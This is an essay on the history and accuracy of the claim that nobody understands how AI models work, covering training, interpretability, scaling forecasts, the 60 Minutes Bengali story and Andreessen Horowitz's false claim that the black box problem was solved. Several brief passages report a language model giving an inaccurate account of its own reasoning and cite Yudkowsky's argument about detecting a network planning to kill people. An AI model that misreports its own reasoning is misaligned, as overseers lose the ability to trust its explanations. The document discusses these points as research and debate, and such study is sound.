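# "Nobody understands how these models work": the history and merits of a public argument about AI risk

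## What it could mean to understand a trained model

Since 2023, heads of AI companies, safety researchers, campaigners and legislators have told the public that "nobody understands how these models work", usually adding that "nobody" includes the people who build the models. They have offered this as a reason to worry about AI, to fund research and to pass laws. Critics answer that talk of mystery is misleading because engineers designed these systems and can inspect every number in them. Much of the disagreement comes from the word "understand", which covers several kinds of knowledge that AI developers have to very different degrees.

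### How training produces a model

The models are neural networks, programs that turn inputs into outputs through a great many simple arithmetic units. The best known are large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Developers train them on enormous amounts of text to predict the next token (a word or part of a word), then train them further to follow instructions.

People write little of such a system. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) lists four ingredients. The architecture fixes which arithmetic happens in which order. The data are the examples. The task is a formula that scores the network's performance on those examples, and the learning rule adjusts the network to improve the score. The list does not include the weights, the numbers that determine what the network does. They start out random, and training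 sets them.

Suppose an artificial neuron receives two inputs, 2 and 3. It has a weight for each, 0.5 and −1, plus a constant of 4. It multiplies each input by its weight, then adds the results and the constant: (2 × 0.5) + (3 × −1) + 4 = 2. Many networks then replace any negative total with zero. This total is positive, so the output is 2.

Now suppose the training data give 3 as the right answer. If we score the error as the squared difference, it is (2 − 3)² = 1. Calculus shows how a small change to each of the neuron's numbers would affect the error, and the usual learning rule, gradient descent, moves each number a small step in the direction that reduces it. With a step size of 0.01, the weights become 0.54 and −0.94 and the constant becomes 4.02. The neuron now outputs 2.28, and the squared error has dropped to about 0.52. A person chose the data, the scoring formula and the step size,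 and the learning rule then produced values, such as 0.54, that nobody chose.

Training repeats this across billions of weights and a vast number of examples, and the network acquires abilities that no programmer specified. Johnson-Yu and Shah, in *You Don't Know Jack About AI* (2024), give the example of a network that learns to tell cats from dogs. It may come to rely on ear shape, though nobody programmed it to do so.

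The arithmetic in a large model is no harder than in the neuron above, but there is far more of it. A model with 7 billion weights is small by 2026 standards, yet reading its weights aloud at one per second, without stopping, would take about 222 years. Doing the multiplications by hand at the same pace would take roughly that long for every token of output.

A computer can recompute a model's output in a fraction of a second, so anyone who has the weights can record every intermediate number, but that record doesn't explain the output. Lillicrap and Kording (2019), in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, point out that fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects. Researchers understand those lines and teach them to students. After training, they also have what amounts to a complete description of the network, but they cannot say how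 it decides that a picture shows a cat, beyond pointing to the weights.

### Marr's three levels

Cognitive scientists faced a version of this problem long before AI developers did, because they too study a system whose parts are simpler than its behaviour. The neuroscientist David Marr (1982) used a supermarket cash register to show that an information-processing machine needs explaining at three levels. Many writers on AI have borrowed this scheme, and *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) applies it to language models.

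| Level | Question | Cash register | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computational | What does the system compute, and why? | It adds up prices to get the bill | It predicts the next token |
| Algorithmic | What steps does it follow, and how does it represent information? | It adds decimal digits from the right and carries | It follows whatever procedure training produced |
| Implementation | What carries out those steps? | Gears, or wires and transistors | Weights and units, running on computer chips |

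Marr thought the levels were only loosely connected. A machine can add in decimal or in binary, and a child with a pencil can follow the same steps as the register's circuits. So someone who knows that the register adds and has its wiring diagram still has to work out which method of addition it uses.

With ordinary software this rarely causes trouble, because a programmer wrote the middle level. Ku and colleagues stress that language models are different because their developers specify the training objective and the algorithms come out of training. Johnson-Yu and Shah illustrate the resulting gap with an invented experiment in which researchers fire rubber ducks of various masses from a slingshot and train a model on the results. The model might predict the acceleration of a new duck very accurately, and the researchers could print out all its matrices (the tables of numbers that hold its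 weights), but they would still not have Newton's second law.

### Five senses of "understand"

Marr's scheme sorts explanations of a finished system, but the public argument also concerns how the system came to be and what it will do next. Understanding a model could mean any of five things: knowing its architecture, knowing why training works, knowing the procedure it learned, explaining a particular output, or predicting its behaviour or abilities in advance.

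The people who build a model know its architecture completely. The writer SE Gyges points out in *Do we understand how neural networks work?* that they could not build it otherwise, because somebody has to write the code. They also know the training method and the objective completely. In this sense, it is wrong to say that AI companies have no idea what they are building, and some critics of the claim that nobody understands these models hold that this knowledge is most of the understanding that matters.

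Why training works so well is a harder question, and the builders have only a partial theory to answer it. Simon and colleagues, who are optimists on the subject, call present understanding "primitive". Engineers found most of their training methods by trial and error, and theory plays little role in their daily work. Older mathematical results about learning gave clean guarantees, but for much simpler models. Neural networks often have more adjustable numbers than they need to fit their training examples, yet they perform better on new examples than those results can explain.

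One exception is the step size, the 0.01 in the neuron above. Theorists worked out how to rescale this setting as a network gets wider, so engineers can find a good value cheaply on a small model and use it to set the value for a large one. But the derivation assumes infinitely wide networks, and Simon and colleagues say it does not fully explain how well the method works at real sizes. They expect a proper theory to emerge, something like a mechanics of learning, and can point to parts of it that already exist.

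The claim is strongest at Marr's middle level, the procedure that a finished model follows. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) says that developers only need to design the training process and "in almost all cases" do not understand the mechanisms that result. Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of research that looks for the specific computations a network's weights carry out. By the paper's demanding standard, this research succeeds when people can use their knowledge of the mechanisms to predict what the network will do, even on arbitrary inputs, or to achieve some other practical goal, such as controlling it.

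One of their examples is modular addition, the arithmetic of clocks, where 9 plus 5 makes 2. A person would add the numbers and subtract 12 if necessary. Researchers trained a small network on this kind of problem and later found that it had learned an odder method based on Fourier transforms, which break signals into waves. The network had a definite procedure that researchers could recover, even though nobody had programmed it. Researchers have since recovered fragments of procedures from much larger models, but as of April 2026 Simon and colleagues still regarded the field as largely qualitative, relying more on human judgement than on mathematical laws.

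A large model's procedure may also have no description short enough for a person to grasp. Lillicrap and Kording compare two games. Three rules are enough never to lose at tic-tac-toe, but nobody has found a comparably short set for Go, despite a long history of instruction books. A network that has learned a great deal about a complicated world may be more like Go. Marr's example of a bottle of gas gives some reason for hope, since temperature and pressure describe the gas usefully without an equation for each particle. Lillicrap and Kording doubt that the comparison applies to brains, because atoms of a gas are interchangeable and brain cells may not be. A network's weights are not interchangeable either. The mechanics that Simon and colleagues have in mind would mostly describe broad statistics of training, so it could succeed without explaining what procedure a given model uses.

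A person whose loan application a model has rejected wants something narrower, the reason for that one decision. Policymakers call this explainability. Sharkey and colleagues treat it as a separate strand of research with its own tools, some of which mask parts of the input and measure how much the output changes. Such a test might show that an applicant's income mattered more than their postcode, without revealing how the model handles incomes in general. Builders can often produce partial explanations like this, but they usually can't fully explain a single output from a large language model. Gyges gives the example of a poem about bees, written on request. The request explains why there is a poem at all, but each word also depends on all the words before it, a small random factor and the model's billions of weights. Asking the model for its reasons doesn't reliably produce the missing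 explanation. Gyges cites research in which a language model added numbers by an unusual internal method and then described the carrying method taught in schools.

The last sense, prediction, is the one where the answer varies most with the question. Developers are good at forecasting a model's average error at predicting text. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) gives the most widely used formula:

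error = e + a/N^α + b/D^β

Here N is the number of weights and D is the amount of training data. Developers estimate the other values from smaller models, then use the formula to forecast the error of a larger one. The error falls smoothly towards a floor, e, as N and D grow.

Forecasting what the larger model will be able to do is much less dependable. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found smooth, predictable improvement on only 18 of them, or 39%. On the others, performance got worse with scale, rose and then fell, jumped suddenly, or was too noisy or showed too little trend to extrapolate. Results also depended on details of the set-up. One common-sense test gave erratic results in the first study but followed a clean trend in another. The models in these studies were far smaller than commercial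 ones, and Lourie and colleagues acknowledge that better measurement may eventually fix the problem. For now, *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* still describes reliable prediction of this kind as "a challenge".

Some of the surprise may come from how researchers score models. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reviews the dispute over "emergent" abilities, which seem to appear suddenly once models reach a certain size. Schaeffer and colleagues argued in 2023 that many of these jumps are artefacts of all-or-nothing marking. For example, a test might count a ten-digit answer only if every digit is right. If a model's accuracy on each digit rises steadily from 50% to 80% to 95%, its chance of a perfect answer jumps from about 0.1% to 11% to 60%, even though the underlying progress is smooth. This is a good point about measurement, but it does not resolve the whole problem. Lourie and colleagues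 cite later work in which some jumps survived a change of metric, and in many uses an almost correct answer is worth nothing.

Researchers can also sometimes predict a model's behaviour without looking inside it. Ku and colleagues describe research that started from the training objective alone. The researchers reasoned that a system trained to predict text should do better when the correct answer is a common piece of text, even on tasks where that ought to make no difference. They tested this by having GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, count the letters in a list. It was right 97% of the time when the answer was 30 and 17% when the answer was 29, presumably because people write "30" more often. Builders can therefore foresee some quite peculiar behaviour, but they lack a general method for doing so. The International AI Safety Report 2026, an assessment by an international group of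 experts, calls new capabilities and behaviour "often difficult to predict, even for developers", as quoted in Computer Weekly's *Second ever international AI safety report published*.

### Unintelligible and secret

People use "black box" both for a system that nobody can make sense of and for one whose owner will not let anybody look inside. Alan Turing (1950) gave an example of the second kind, a small program he had written for the Manchester computer that answered any sixteen-figure number with another. He defied anyone to predict its replies from earlier ones, but showing people the code would have ended the puzzle. Many leading AI models are secret too. Ku and colleagues note that outsiders often cannot get the weights or the training data and have to rely on studying behaviour. Publishing these would help outsiders a lot, but it would only give them the access that the builders already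 have. Simon and colleagues point out that a deep learning researcher with full access can record every weight and every step of training, and that the obstacle to a theory is complexity. So if even the builders do not understand their models, secrecy cannot be the reason.

### The claim before 2023

The idea is about as old as the idea of machine learning. In the same 1950 paper, Turing proposed building a simple "child" machine and teaching it, and remarked that the teacher would often be "very largely ignorant of quite what is going on inside". He added that the teacher might still predict the pupil's behaviour to some extent, so he was already distinguishing between understanding a machine's internal process and predicting its behaviour. He made these remarks without alarm, in answer to the objection that machines can only do what people know how to order them to do.

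By 2017 the idea had reached the technology press. An *MIT Technology Review* article about an experimental Nvidia car, which had learned to drive by watching a human, said that no one really knows how the most advanced algorithms do what they do. The news site Slashdot circulated it under two headlines, *The Dark Secret At the Heart of AI* and *A Big Problem With AI*, the second of which added that even AI's creators can't explain how it works. Politicians and executives would later use similar wording, but the worry in 2017 was that nobody could explain a machine's individual decisions.

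Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) to study risks from advanced AI, used the claim to help argue that such AI would kill everyone. In item 25 of *AGI Ruin*, a long list of reasons to expect this outcome published in June 2022, Yudkowsky wrote that we have "no idea what's actually going on inside the giant inscrutable matrices", and complained that pretty diagrams of a network's activity do not help us tell whether it was planning to kill us. "Giant inscrutable matrices" became a stock phrase in AI safety circles. A later item adds that even if people could see what the numbers represent, it would probably be too alien to translate well into human thought. The modular addition network supports that idea a little, since it does clock arithmetic in a strange way, but this is far from alien thought. Yudkowsky also did not think that better understanding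 would be enough. According to item 26, finding out that a medium-strength system was planning to kill us would not tell anyone how to build a stronger one that wasn't.

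## An open letter and two television interviews: how the claim spread from 2023

Yudkowsky was writing for people who already followed AI safety, but nine months later the claim reached a far larger audience. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of powerful technologies, published the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) on 22 March. The letter called on AI labs to stop training anything more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and complained that labs were racing to build systems that "no one – not even their creators – can understand, predict, or reliably control". It had 27,565 signatures by 5 May and has since passed 31,000.

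The signatories footnoted several of their statements but not this one, and they never said which kind of understanding was missing. They also put understanding, prediction and control into one sentence, though these are different abilities. The sentence is too strong, because developers in 2023 could predict some things about their models and control them to a fair extent.

A more careful version of the claim came out in April. *Eight Things to Know about Large Language Models* (Bowman, 2023) addressed the policymakers, advocates and scholars who had just started paying attention to the subject, and it treated prediction, control and understanding as separate points. Samuel Bowman worked at New York University and at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude.

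Bowman reported that OpenAI had accurately forecast a key overall measure of GPT-4's performance, using small models that together took about 0.1% of the final model's resources. Specific skills were harder to predict. The developers of GPT-3, an earlier OpenAI model, apparently discovered only after training it that it could learn a practical task from a handful of examples. Several months after its release, researchers found that it did better on hard problems if they asked it to write out its reasoning. Bowman therefore described a lab that trains a larger model as "buying a mystery box". Professional forecasters also underestimated progress when they predicted, in summer 2021, how well language models would do on two tests over the next four years. Within a year, the models had substantially beaten the forecast for 2024.

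Bowman wrote that developers can steer a model by wording prompts carefully, giving it examples of good answers, or rewarding the answers people prefer. Developers can build useful products with these methods, but can't guarantee that a model will behave well in every situation.

Bowman's point about understanding concerned the procedure a model has learned and the reasons for its outputs. He said that, as of early 2023, no technique could satisfactorily show "what kinds of knowledge, reasoning, or goals a model is using". He also argued that because models have hundreds of billions of connections, any precise explanation would be too complex for a human to understand. That is a forecast about what research can achieve, and the number of connections alone does not prove it. Marr's bottle of gas has far more particles, and physicists can still explain its behavior. Bowman's claim covers only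 precise explanations, so rougher ones that people could use may still be possible.

### The model that "taught itself" Bengali

On 16 April 2023 the CBS programme *60 Minutes* broadcast an interview with Sundar Pichai, the chief executive of Google. According to the CBS News transcript, *Is artificial intelligence advancing too quickly?*, the correspondent Scott Pelley told viewers that some AI systems were teaching themselves unexpected skills and that this was "not well understood". His example was a Google program that had adapted "on its own" after someone prompted it in the language of Bangladesh, "which it was not trained to know". James Manyika, a senior vice president at Google, added that after very little prompting in Bengali it could "now translate all of Bengali".

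Pichai next said that everyone in the field calls one aspect of these systems a "black box", because you "can't quite tell why it said this, or why it got wrong". Pelley asked why Google had turned something loose on society without fully understanding it. Pichai replied, "I don't think we fully understand how a human mind works either."

Taken by itself, Pichai's admission was modest and accurate. He was talking about explaining particular outputs, and he said that researchers had some ideas and were improving. But the programme had placed his remark straight after the story of a machine that picked up Bengali on its own, so it sounded like an expert confirming that story. According to Fox News, the programme promoted the episode on Twitter as "mysterious behavior". Quartz repeated the Bengali story as fact and wrote that Pichai had "confirmed" that AI systems still surprise experts. The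 next day, Koberg (2023) appeared under the headline *Google CEO admits he, experts 'don't fully understand' how AI works*, which left out that Pichai was talking about particular outputs.

The Bengali story was false. CBS told The Daily Beast that the program was PaLM, a language model Google had shown in 2022. Margaret Mitchell, a former co-lead of Google's AI ethics team who had moved to the AI company Hugging Face, pointed to Google's own paper on PaLM. As BuzzFeed News reported, the paper gives Bengali as 0.026% of the training data. That is roughly 194 million tokens. Even if every Bengali word took four tokens, PaLM's training data would have included nearly 50 million Bengali words, enough to fill several hundred novels.

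Google then defended a narrower statement. Jason Post, a spokesperson, told BuzzFeed News that the company had never denied training PaLM on Bengali. Post said Google had trained the model to complete sentences in many languages, but not to translate or answer questions, which it had learned to do by itself. Pichai had made a stronger claim at Google's 2022 developer conference, that PaLM "has never seen parallel sentences between Bengali and English".

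That was false too. Briakou, Cherry and Foster, two of them at Google, searched PaLM's training data for sentences that appeared alongside their translations (*Searching for Needles in a Haystack*, 2023). They found more than 30 million such pairs across 44 languages, including 43,046 in Bengali and English. Post was right that Google had not set out to teach PaLM to translate. The pairs came from web pages, books and conversations in which people happened to use two languages.

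Emily Bender, a computational linguist at the University of Washington, asked what "all of Bengali" meant and how anybody had tested it. Briakou and colleagues provide a partial answer. They had PaLM translate about a thousand sentences from English Wikipedia into Bengali. With the usual prompt and no examples, its output was in Bengali only 66.5% of the time. When the prompt included five sample translations, the output was always in Bengali, though not always a good translation. Manyika was right that a little prompting makes a big difference, but "all of Bengali" was an exaggeration.

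A real puzzle remained after these corrections. Briakou and colleagues also trained small versions of PaLM with and without the translation pairs and tested them on French, German, Spanish and Italian. Removing the pairs lowered a 1-billion-weight model's score for translating into English from 12.5 to 5.1 on a standard quality measure, but lowered an 8-billion-weight model's score only from 24.0 to 22.2. The larger model seemed able to learn from weaker clues. The researchers were surprised that another 8-billion-weight model, trained with almost all the non-English text removed, could still translate a little from languages written in the Latin alphabet. These models were too poor at Bengali to show how much the Bengali pairs mattered, and they were far smaller than PaLM itself, which has 540 billion weights.

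The broadcast treated two separate questions as one. A published paper showed whether PaLM had been trained on Bengali, but no source could explain how a large network turns scraps of bilingual text into an ability to translate. Pelley presented the whole episode as a mystery, so viewers had no reason to suspect that part of it had a simple answer. Bender (2023) wrote in *Google CEO peddles #AIhype on CBS 60 minutes* that if you "create ignorance about the training data", the system's performance will of course be surprising. Mitchell suspected that Google's executives did not know what was in their company's data sheet, and wrote on Twitter that they were "incentivised not to understand".

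Bender also objected to Pichai's comparison with the human mind. In AIwire's *Sundar Pichai Interview Stokes Debate on True Capabilities of AI Chatbots* (2023), she calls it a "rhetorical sleight of hand", since companies do not release human beings on society as products. She told BuzzFeed News that talk of mysterious properties makes regulation harder and allows companies to shift responsibility onto their systems. The signatories of the open letter, by contrast, had used the claim that nobody understands these models to demand regulation, and had cited a paper Bender co-wrote as evidence of the risks.

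Some of the debunking went too far. The Daily Beast wrote that the model "didn't teach itself a new skill", but nobody had deliberately taught PaLM to translate, and the experiments with smaller models suggest that copying ready-made translations does not fully explain its ability.

### Comparisons with the brain

*60 Minutes* returned to the subject on 8 October 2023 with an interview of Geoffrey Hinton, who had shared the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, for work on neural networks and had recently left Google. In CBS News' *"Godfather of Artificial Intelligence" Geoffrey Hinton on the promise, risks* (2023), Hinton tells Pelley that "we have a very good idea of sort of roughly what it's doing", but that once a system gets really complicated, researchers don't know what is going on "any more than we know what's going on in your brain".

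Pelley objected that people had designed the system. Hinton answered that people had designed the learning algorithm, which was "a bit like designing the principle of evolution". The algorithm then works on data and produces complicated networks, and "we don't really understand exactly how" they do what they do. This narrow version of the claim is a good one because it acknowledges what the builders know and specifies that they don't understand the procedures the networks learn.

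His comparison with the brain is less exact, because a researcher can copy a network, change one number in it and run it again, which no neuroscientist can do with a person's brain.

Hinton used the comparison with the brain to show how little anyone knew about AI, and concluded that it was time for experiments to understand it and for governments to regulate it. Pichai had used the comparison to make the same ignorance sound normal. On 30 May 2024, Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, used it as Pichai had, when Nicholas Thompson, who runs *The Atlantic*, interviewed him by video link at a conference in Geneva. According to Digital Watch's *Keynote interview with Sam Altman (remote) and Nick Thompson (in-person)* (2024), a machine-made transcript, Thompson recalled Altman saying a year earlier that he would worry less about AI if people could understand what was happening inside it,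 and asked whether OpenAI had solved that problem.

"We certainly have not solved interpretability," Altman said. Thompson asked whether this was a reason to stop releasing more powerful models. Altman replied that we don't understand Thompson's brain "at a neuron-by-neuron level" either, but we know he can follow rules and can ask him to explain his thinking. He added that the behaviour of OpenAI's systems was "extremely well characterized".

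Altman admitted that OpenAI did not understand its models in the sense of being able to explain their internal procedures, but he claimed that it understood how they behaved. This is a reasonable argument, because people rely on many things that they have tested thoroughly but cannot fully explain. It is a weaker answer to Thompson, who had asked about new models. Tests of GPT-4 do not show how its successor will behave, and a few minutes earlier Altman had predicted that the next model would be much better in some areas and "surprisingly not as much better in others". Bowman's comparison of a new model to a mystery box was therefore still fair.

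The comparison with Thompson's brain also has problems. As Bowman had warned, a model's account of its own reasoning can be systematically misleading. And we trust strangers whose brains we cannot read partly because we know a lot about human beings in general. Later in the same interview, Altman said it was a mistake to assume that AI systems think like humans, and that he tried to regard them as "an alien intelligence". If he is right, our experience of other people is a poor guide to what a model will do.

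The press again reported the admission without the qualification. In the Philippines, Inquirer ran the headline *Sam Altman admits OpenAI doesn't understand how AI works*. Altman's answer in Harvard Magazine's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Speaks About AI at Harvard* was more precise. He thought people could understand the systems "in important ways", even if they could not say what every artificial neuron was doing. In 2025 an Axios column brought his Geneva remark to general readers again, along with a line from an essay by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic.

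By then the claim had become a preface to discussions of AI. *Voodoo, Alchemy, and Incantations*, a Georgia State University blog post, recommends opening any explanation of generative AI with a disclaimer that not even its creators fully understand it. It also suggests that critics who dismiss language models as "stochastic parrots" (Bender's phrase for systems that string words together without understanding them) may be underestimating them, because simple probability machines would be easier to explain. But a system can be hard to explain without being intelligent, as the weather is. Bender had objected to roughly this use of mystery in 2023.

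### A five-word message, and what the public believes

Pichai and Altman made their admissions under questioning, but Ruthenis (2023) proposed spreading the claim on purpose. In *Most People Don't Realize We Have No Idea How Our AIs Work*, posted on 21 December on LessWrong, an online forum where AI safety researchers discuss their work, Ruthenis argued that specialists take their ignorance for granted while the public has never heard of it. Ruthenis believed that most people think of AI as ordinary software, in which a human wrote and understands every function, and that learning otherwise would worry them more and give campaigners for regulation "political currency you can spend". Because a message to the public has room for about five words, Ruthenis suggested "Powerful AIs Are Black Boxes".

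Ruthenis draws much the same distinction as Hinton, despite the words "no idea" in the post's title. Ruthenis grants that researchers have "some guesses" and a few hard-won insights even about a trained model's algorithms.

A commenter on Ruthenis's post pointed out that many other technologies are also poorly understood. Engineers can usually work out why a plane or a bridge behaves oddly, but they often can't with a new plant variety or most medicines, and trained models are more like these. Yet the commenter thought it would be "at least a little bit misleading" to say that "we have no idea" how plant varieties or drugs work.

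Other commenters answered that the dangers of plants and drugs are limited, because a drug harms only those who take it and a new crop does not resist control in any unusual way, while an AI smarter than people might. One argued that people had become less wary of genetically engineered plants because humans had bred plants for millennia and could rule out many dangers from experience, even without knowing the mechanisms. Ruthenis added that people who stop classing AI with bridges should think it less safe than before, and that the change does not make it as safe as a plant.

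These are fair replies to anyone who finds the comparison reassuring, but they concede that ignorance of the mechanism can be tolerable in medicines, and so cannot by itself justify alarm about AI. The case for alarm has to rest on how much harm a system could do, how long people have used similar ones safely, and how well testing can catch the problems. The complaint about wording also still holds, because "no idea" would be a strange description of a medicine that had passed its trials.

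A second critic in the thread brought up weather and rocket exhaust. Engineers can't redirect the exhaust in detail after ignition, but they can design the rocket to make the exhaust do what they want. Developers likewise have a lot of control over a model through its training data, which allows some confident predictions. The commenter predicted that every language model that is good at chess has plenty of chess in its training data, with "absolutely 0.0 exceptions". Mitchell was right when she reasoned the same way about Bengali.

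Ruthenis replied that many people are comfortable with AI because they assume it is "just software", so hearing that it is as chaotic as the weather would hardly calm them. That may well be true, but it concerns the message's effect rather than its accuracy. Another commenter accepted the comparison with the weather but thought it "quite a stretch" to conclude that we have no idea how AI works. Two suggested replacements, "AIs are trained, not designed" and "we GROW AI", were closer to the facts. The second came from someone who gives talks about AI safety to students and politicians.

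The whole plan depended on what the public believed, and Ruthenis admitted to having no hard data on that. Later, in August 2025, the Searchlight Institute and Tavern Research polled 2,301 American adults and published the full dataset, which Mishra (2026) analysed in *How do people think AI works?*. The pollsters asked what a chatbot is doing when it answers a question.

| Answer | Share |
|---|---|
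| Looking up the exact answer in a database | 45% |
| Guessing which words come next, from learned patterns | 28% |
| Following a script of prewritten responses | 21% |
| Passing the question to a human, who writes the answer | 6% |

Regular chatbot users did no better, with 27% choosing the answer about guessing words. On a separate question about how such systems learn to write, 39% correctly said that they read huge amounts of text, 33% said that programmers wrote down rules, and 23% said that people typed in answers to millions of questions.

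Ruthenis was right that most people have the wrong picture of how chatbots work, but only partly right about what that picture is. A third of respondents chose hand-written rules, the belief the post was mainly aimed at. The most common mistake was to think of a chatbot as something like a search engine. Two thirds chose either the database or the script, both of which imply that the answer existed before anyone asked the question. People who believe that probably also assume an engineer could find out where a bad answer came from.

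Mishra draws a more practical conclusion, that people who think a chatbot retrieves verified facts will trust it too much. Only 51% knew that AI "hallucination" means making things up. "Powerful AIs Are Black Boxes" would not correct the belief that a chatbot looks up facts, since a black box could contain a database. Even the right answer in the table, that a chatbot predicts the next word, can mislead, because, as Bowman cautions, it leaves out the internal representations that models build. For instance, models that learned a board game only from written lists of moves also learned to track the state of the board.

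Mishra reports no poll question about whether developers understand their own systems, the belief Ruthenis most wanted to change. The poll also doesn't test whether people's support for regulation changes when they learn that developers lack this understanding.

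## An investment firm tells two governments that the problem is solved

By December 2023, when Ruthenis proposed telling the public that "Powerful AIs Are Black Boxes", Andreessen Horowitz had already told the White House and the US Senate that this problem no longer existed. Andreessen Horowitz, often called a16z, is a venture capital firm that invested early in Facebook, Slack and Lyft. In late 2023 it was lobbying against new rules for AI.

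President Biden signed an executive order on AI on 30 October. The Press Herald reported that it laid out a plan for the government to develop guidelines for testing and approving AI models. Four days after the signing, Andreessen Horowitz published a letter to Biden. The firm wrote that advocates of safety guidelines often bring up the "black box" nature of AI models, but that "recent advancements in the AI sector have resolved this issue", without specifying which advancements.

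The letter's signatories included the chief executives of Shopify, an e-commerce company, and of two AI start-ups, Replit and Mistral, according to the Press Herald. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, also list the programmer John Carmack, the economist Tyler Cowen and Yann LeCun, who led AI research at Meta and had shared the Turing Award with Hinton. Their list appears in *Do experts understand what's going on inside AIs?*, a page on the website of their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

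On 6 December, Martin Casado, a general partner at the firm, made the same claim to a Senate forum on AI risk and "doomsday scenarios". In *Written Statement of Martin Casado* (2023), he described the black box objection as the complaint that the reasoning behind a model's conclusions is not "explainable", and wrote that recent advances "have now solved this problem". He gave no data or source for this, although he began the statement by criticising people who predict disaster with "minimal or no data".

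The firm also sent the sentence from the Biden letter to a House of Lords committee's inquiry into large language models. Much of this submission matches Casado's Senate text, with British references substituted for some but not all of the American ones. In the extracts reposted as *Andreesen Horowitz—written evidence on Large Language Models*, the firm tells British legislators that "America's AI leadership is crucial" before turning to the UK's place as a technological beacon.

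### Why the firm wanted the black box solved

The sentence was part of an argument against regulating open models, whose developers publish the weights so that anyone can download, run and modify them. Casado's statement compares them to open-source software, where thousands of programmers can read the code and find its flaws. Flaws in a closed program may stay hidden for much longer. Casado concluded that open source is safer, and that all this scrutiny "makes overbearing regulations unnecessary".

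The argument works for ordinary software because programmers can read the code. If a model is a black box even to its developers, letting more people inspect its weights doesn't help much. Casado had to answer this objection, and in his next sentence he said that the industry had solved the problem and so ensured "the integrity of open source code models".

Casado said that fears about AI were exaggerated, but he and his firm also treated the black box as a standard argument for regulation that they needed to answer. This is good evidence of how widely the claim that nobody understands these models had spread since the open letter in March.

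They could have answered it truthfully by arguing that models should be open because nobody understands them yet, and publishing the weights lets outsiders study their insides. Casado's own third argument was that academics need open models for their research. Yudkowsky and Soares, who are about as far from Casado on AI risk as anyone, were impressed by interpretability work from the independent lab Transluce, which traced the cause of Llama 3.1's wrong answer that 9.11 is bigger than 9.9. Meta had published that model's weights.

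That argument would have been more honest, but it would have shown only that publishing weights helps people look for problems, not that they will find them in time. Axios' *AI startups and academics get louder in DC* (2024) also reports government fears that open models threaten national security. Once a developer has published a model's weights, it cannot take them back. Ignorance about how models work is therefore a reason to be careful about releasing them as well as a reason to let more people study them.

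The firm's other arguments did not depend on the black box. It warned of regulatory capture, in which established companies shape the rules to keep out competitors. Ben Horowitz, one of the firm's founders, told Axios that parts of the executive order were "stunningly obviously regulatory capture", including its approach to open source. The Press Herald reported similar worries outside the firm. Garry Tan, who heads the start-up incubator Y Combinator, feared rules that only the largest companies could satisfy. Andrew Ng, who helped found Google's AI lab, thought Big Tech's lobbyists might get regulation written in their favour.

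Andreessen Horowitz had a financial interest in the outcome, just as the big AI companies did. In a letter to a California state senator about a later AI bill, Andreessen Horowitz (2024) said it had invested in nearly 100 AI companies, including developers of open models. That interest doesn't refute the firm's point about competition, which could be right even if the sentence about black boxes was wrong.

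The Lords committee seems to have taken the competition argument seriously. Its February 2024 report called for competition to be an "explicit AI policy objective", according to techUK's summary, *House of Lords inquiry report on LLMs released*. But the committee also recommended a "nuanced approach" to open and closed models and asked the government to review the security implications quickly. It would have had less reason to ask for that review if it had believed the black box problem was solved.

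### The rebuttal and the concessions

The blogger Scott Alexander was an early public critic of the firm's claim. He wrote in *Links For February 2024* that no AI researcher would support it, despite "some recent promising first steps". Alexander thought the firm either did not understand the basics of a field it was investing in or was "committing perjury".

Both parts of this go a little too far. Perjury means lying under oath, and the firm's letter to the Lords was unsworn. At least one very eminent AI researcher, LeCun, had apparently supported the claim by signing the letter to Biden, though he may not have agreed with every sentence in it or even noticed this one.

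Yudkowsky and Soares quote Neel Nanda, who runs the mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind: "Almost any researcher in machine learning should have known that this statement was false." Nanda added that the statement was outside the bounds of reasonable misinterpretation. Yudkowsky and Soares also quote Leo Gao, an interpretability researcher at OpenAI, who said in 2024 that it was "quite accurate to say we don't understand how neural networks work".

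Even on a generous reading, the explainability tools that existed in 2023 do not support Casado's claim that the industry had made the reasoning of large language models explainable. The tools were not new, and they could not reveal that reasoning.

Yudkowsky and Soares give Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov, as an example of a machine that really was not a black box. Its engineers could have said exactly what every number in it meant and predicted with some confidence how changing one would change its play. In late 2023, by comparison, interpretability researchers had only begun matching activity inside small language models to recognisable concepts.

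By June 2024 two of the people behind the claim had acknowledged that it was false. Carmack said that he "hadn't proofread" the letter he had signed. He called the statement "clearly incorrect" but added, "I don't care much about that issue". Casado, who had made the claim to the Senate under his own name, admitted this when pressed. Yudkowsky and Soares say that, as far as they know, neither the firm nor any signatory has contacted either government to correct the record.

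Those two writers are also arguing a case, and they sometimes overstate it in the other direction. They estimate that interpretability has achieved less than a thousandth of the understanding that Deep Blue's engineers had, a figure they say they did not calculate but stand by. They also write that neuroscientists know more about AI researchers' brains than the researchers know about their AIs. It is hard to see how anyone could measure that. Still, their page gives a far more accurate idea of the field than the firm's letter does.

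Researchers have continued to describe the problem as unsolved. In January 2025, fourteen months after the letter to Biden, Sharkey and colleagues, including Nanda and several Anthropic employees, published a paper on the field's open problems. In a later interview with 80,000 Hours, an organisation that gives career advice, Nanda said the work sometimes feels like "trying to invent a new scientific field".

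### Did the laboratories invite the mistake?

Stephen Casper of MIT, another co-author of that paper, thought that interpretability researchers were partly responsible for the firm's error. He made this point in *EIS XIII: Reflections on Anthropic's SAE Research Circa May 2024*, a LessWrong post he wrote in May 2024, on the day Anthropic released a much-publicised paper that used sparse autoencoders (SAEs). These tools break a model's internal activity into features, which are patterns that researchers can match to recognisable concepts.

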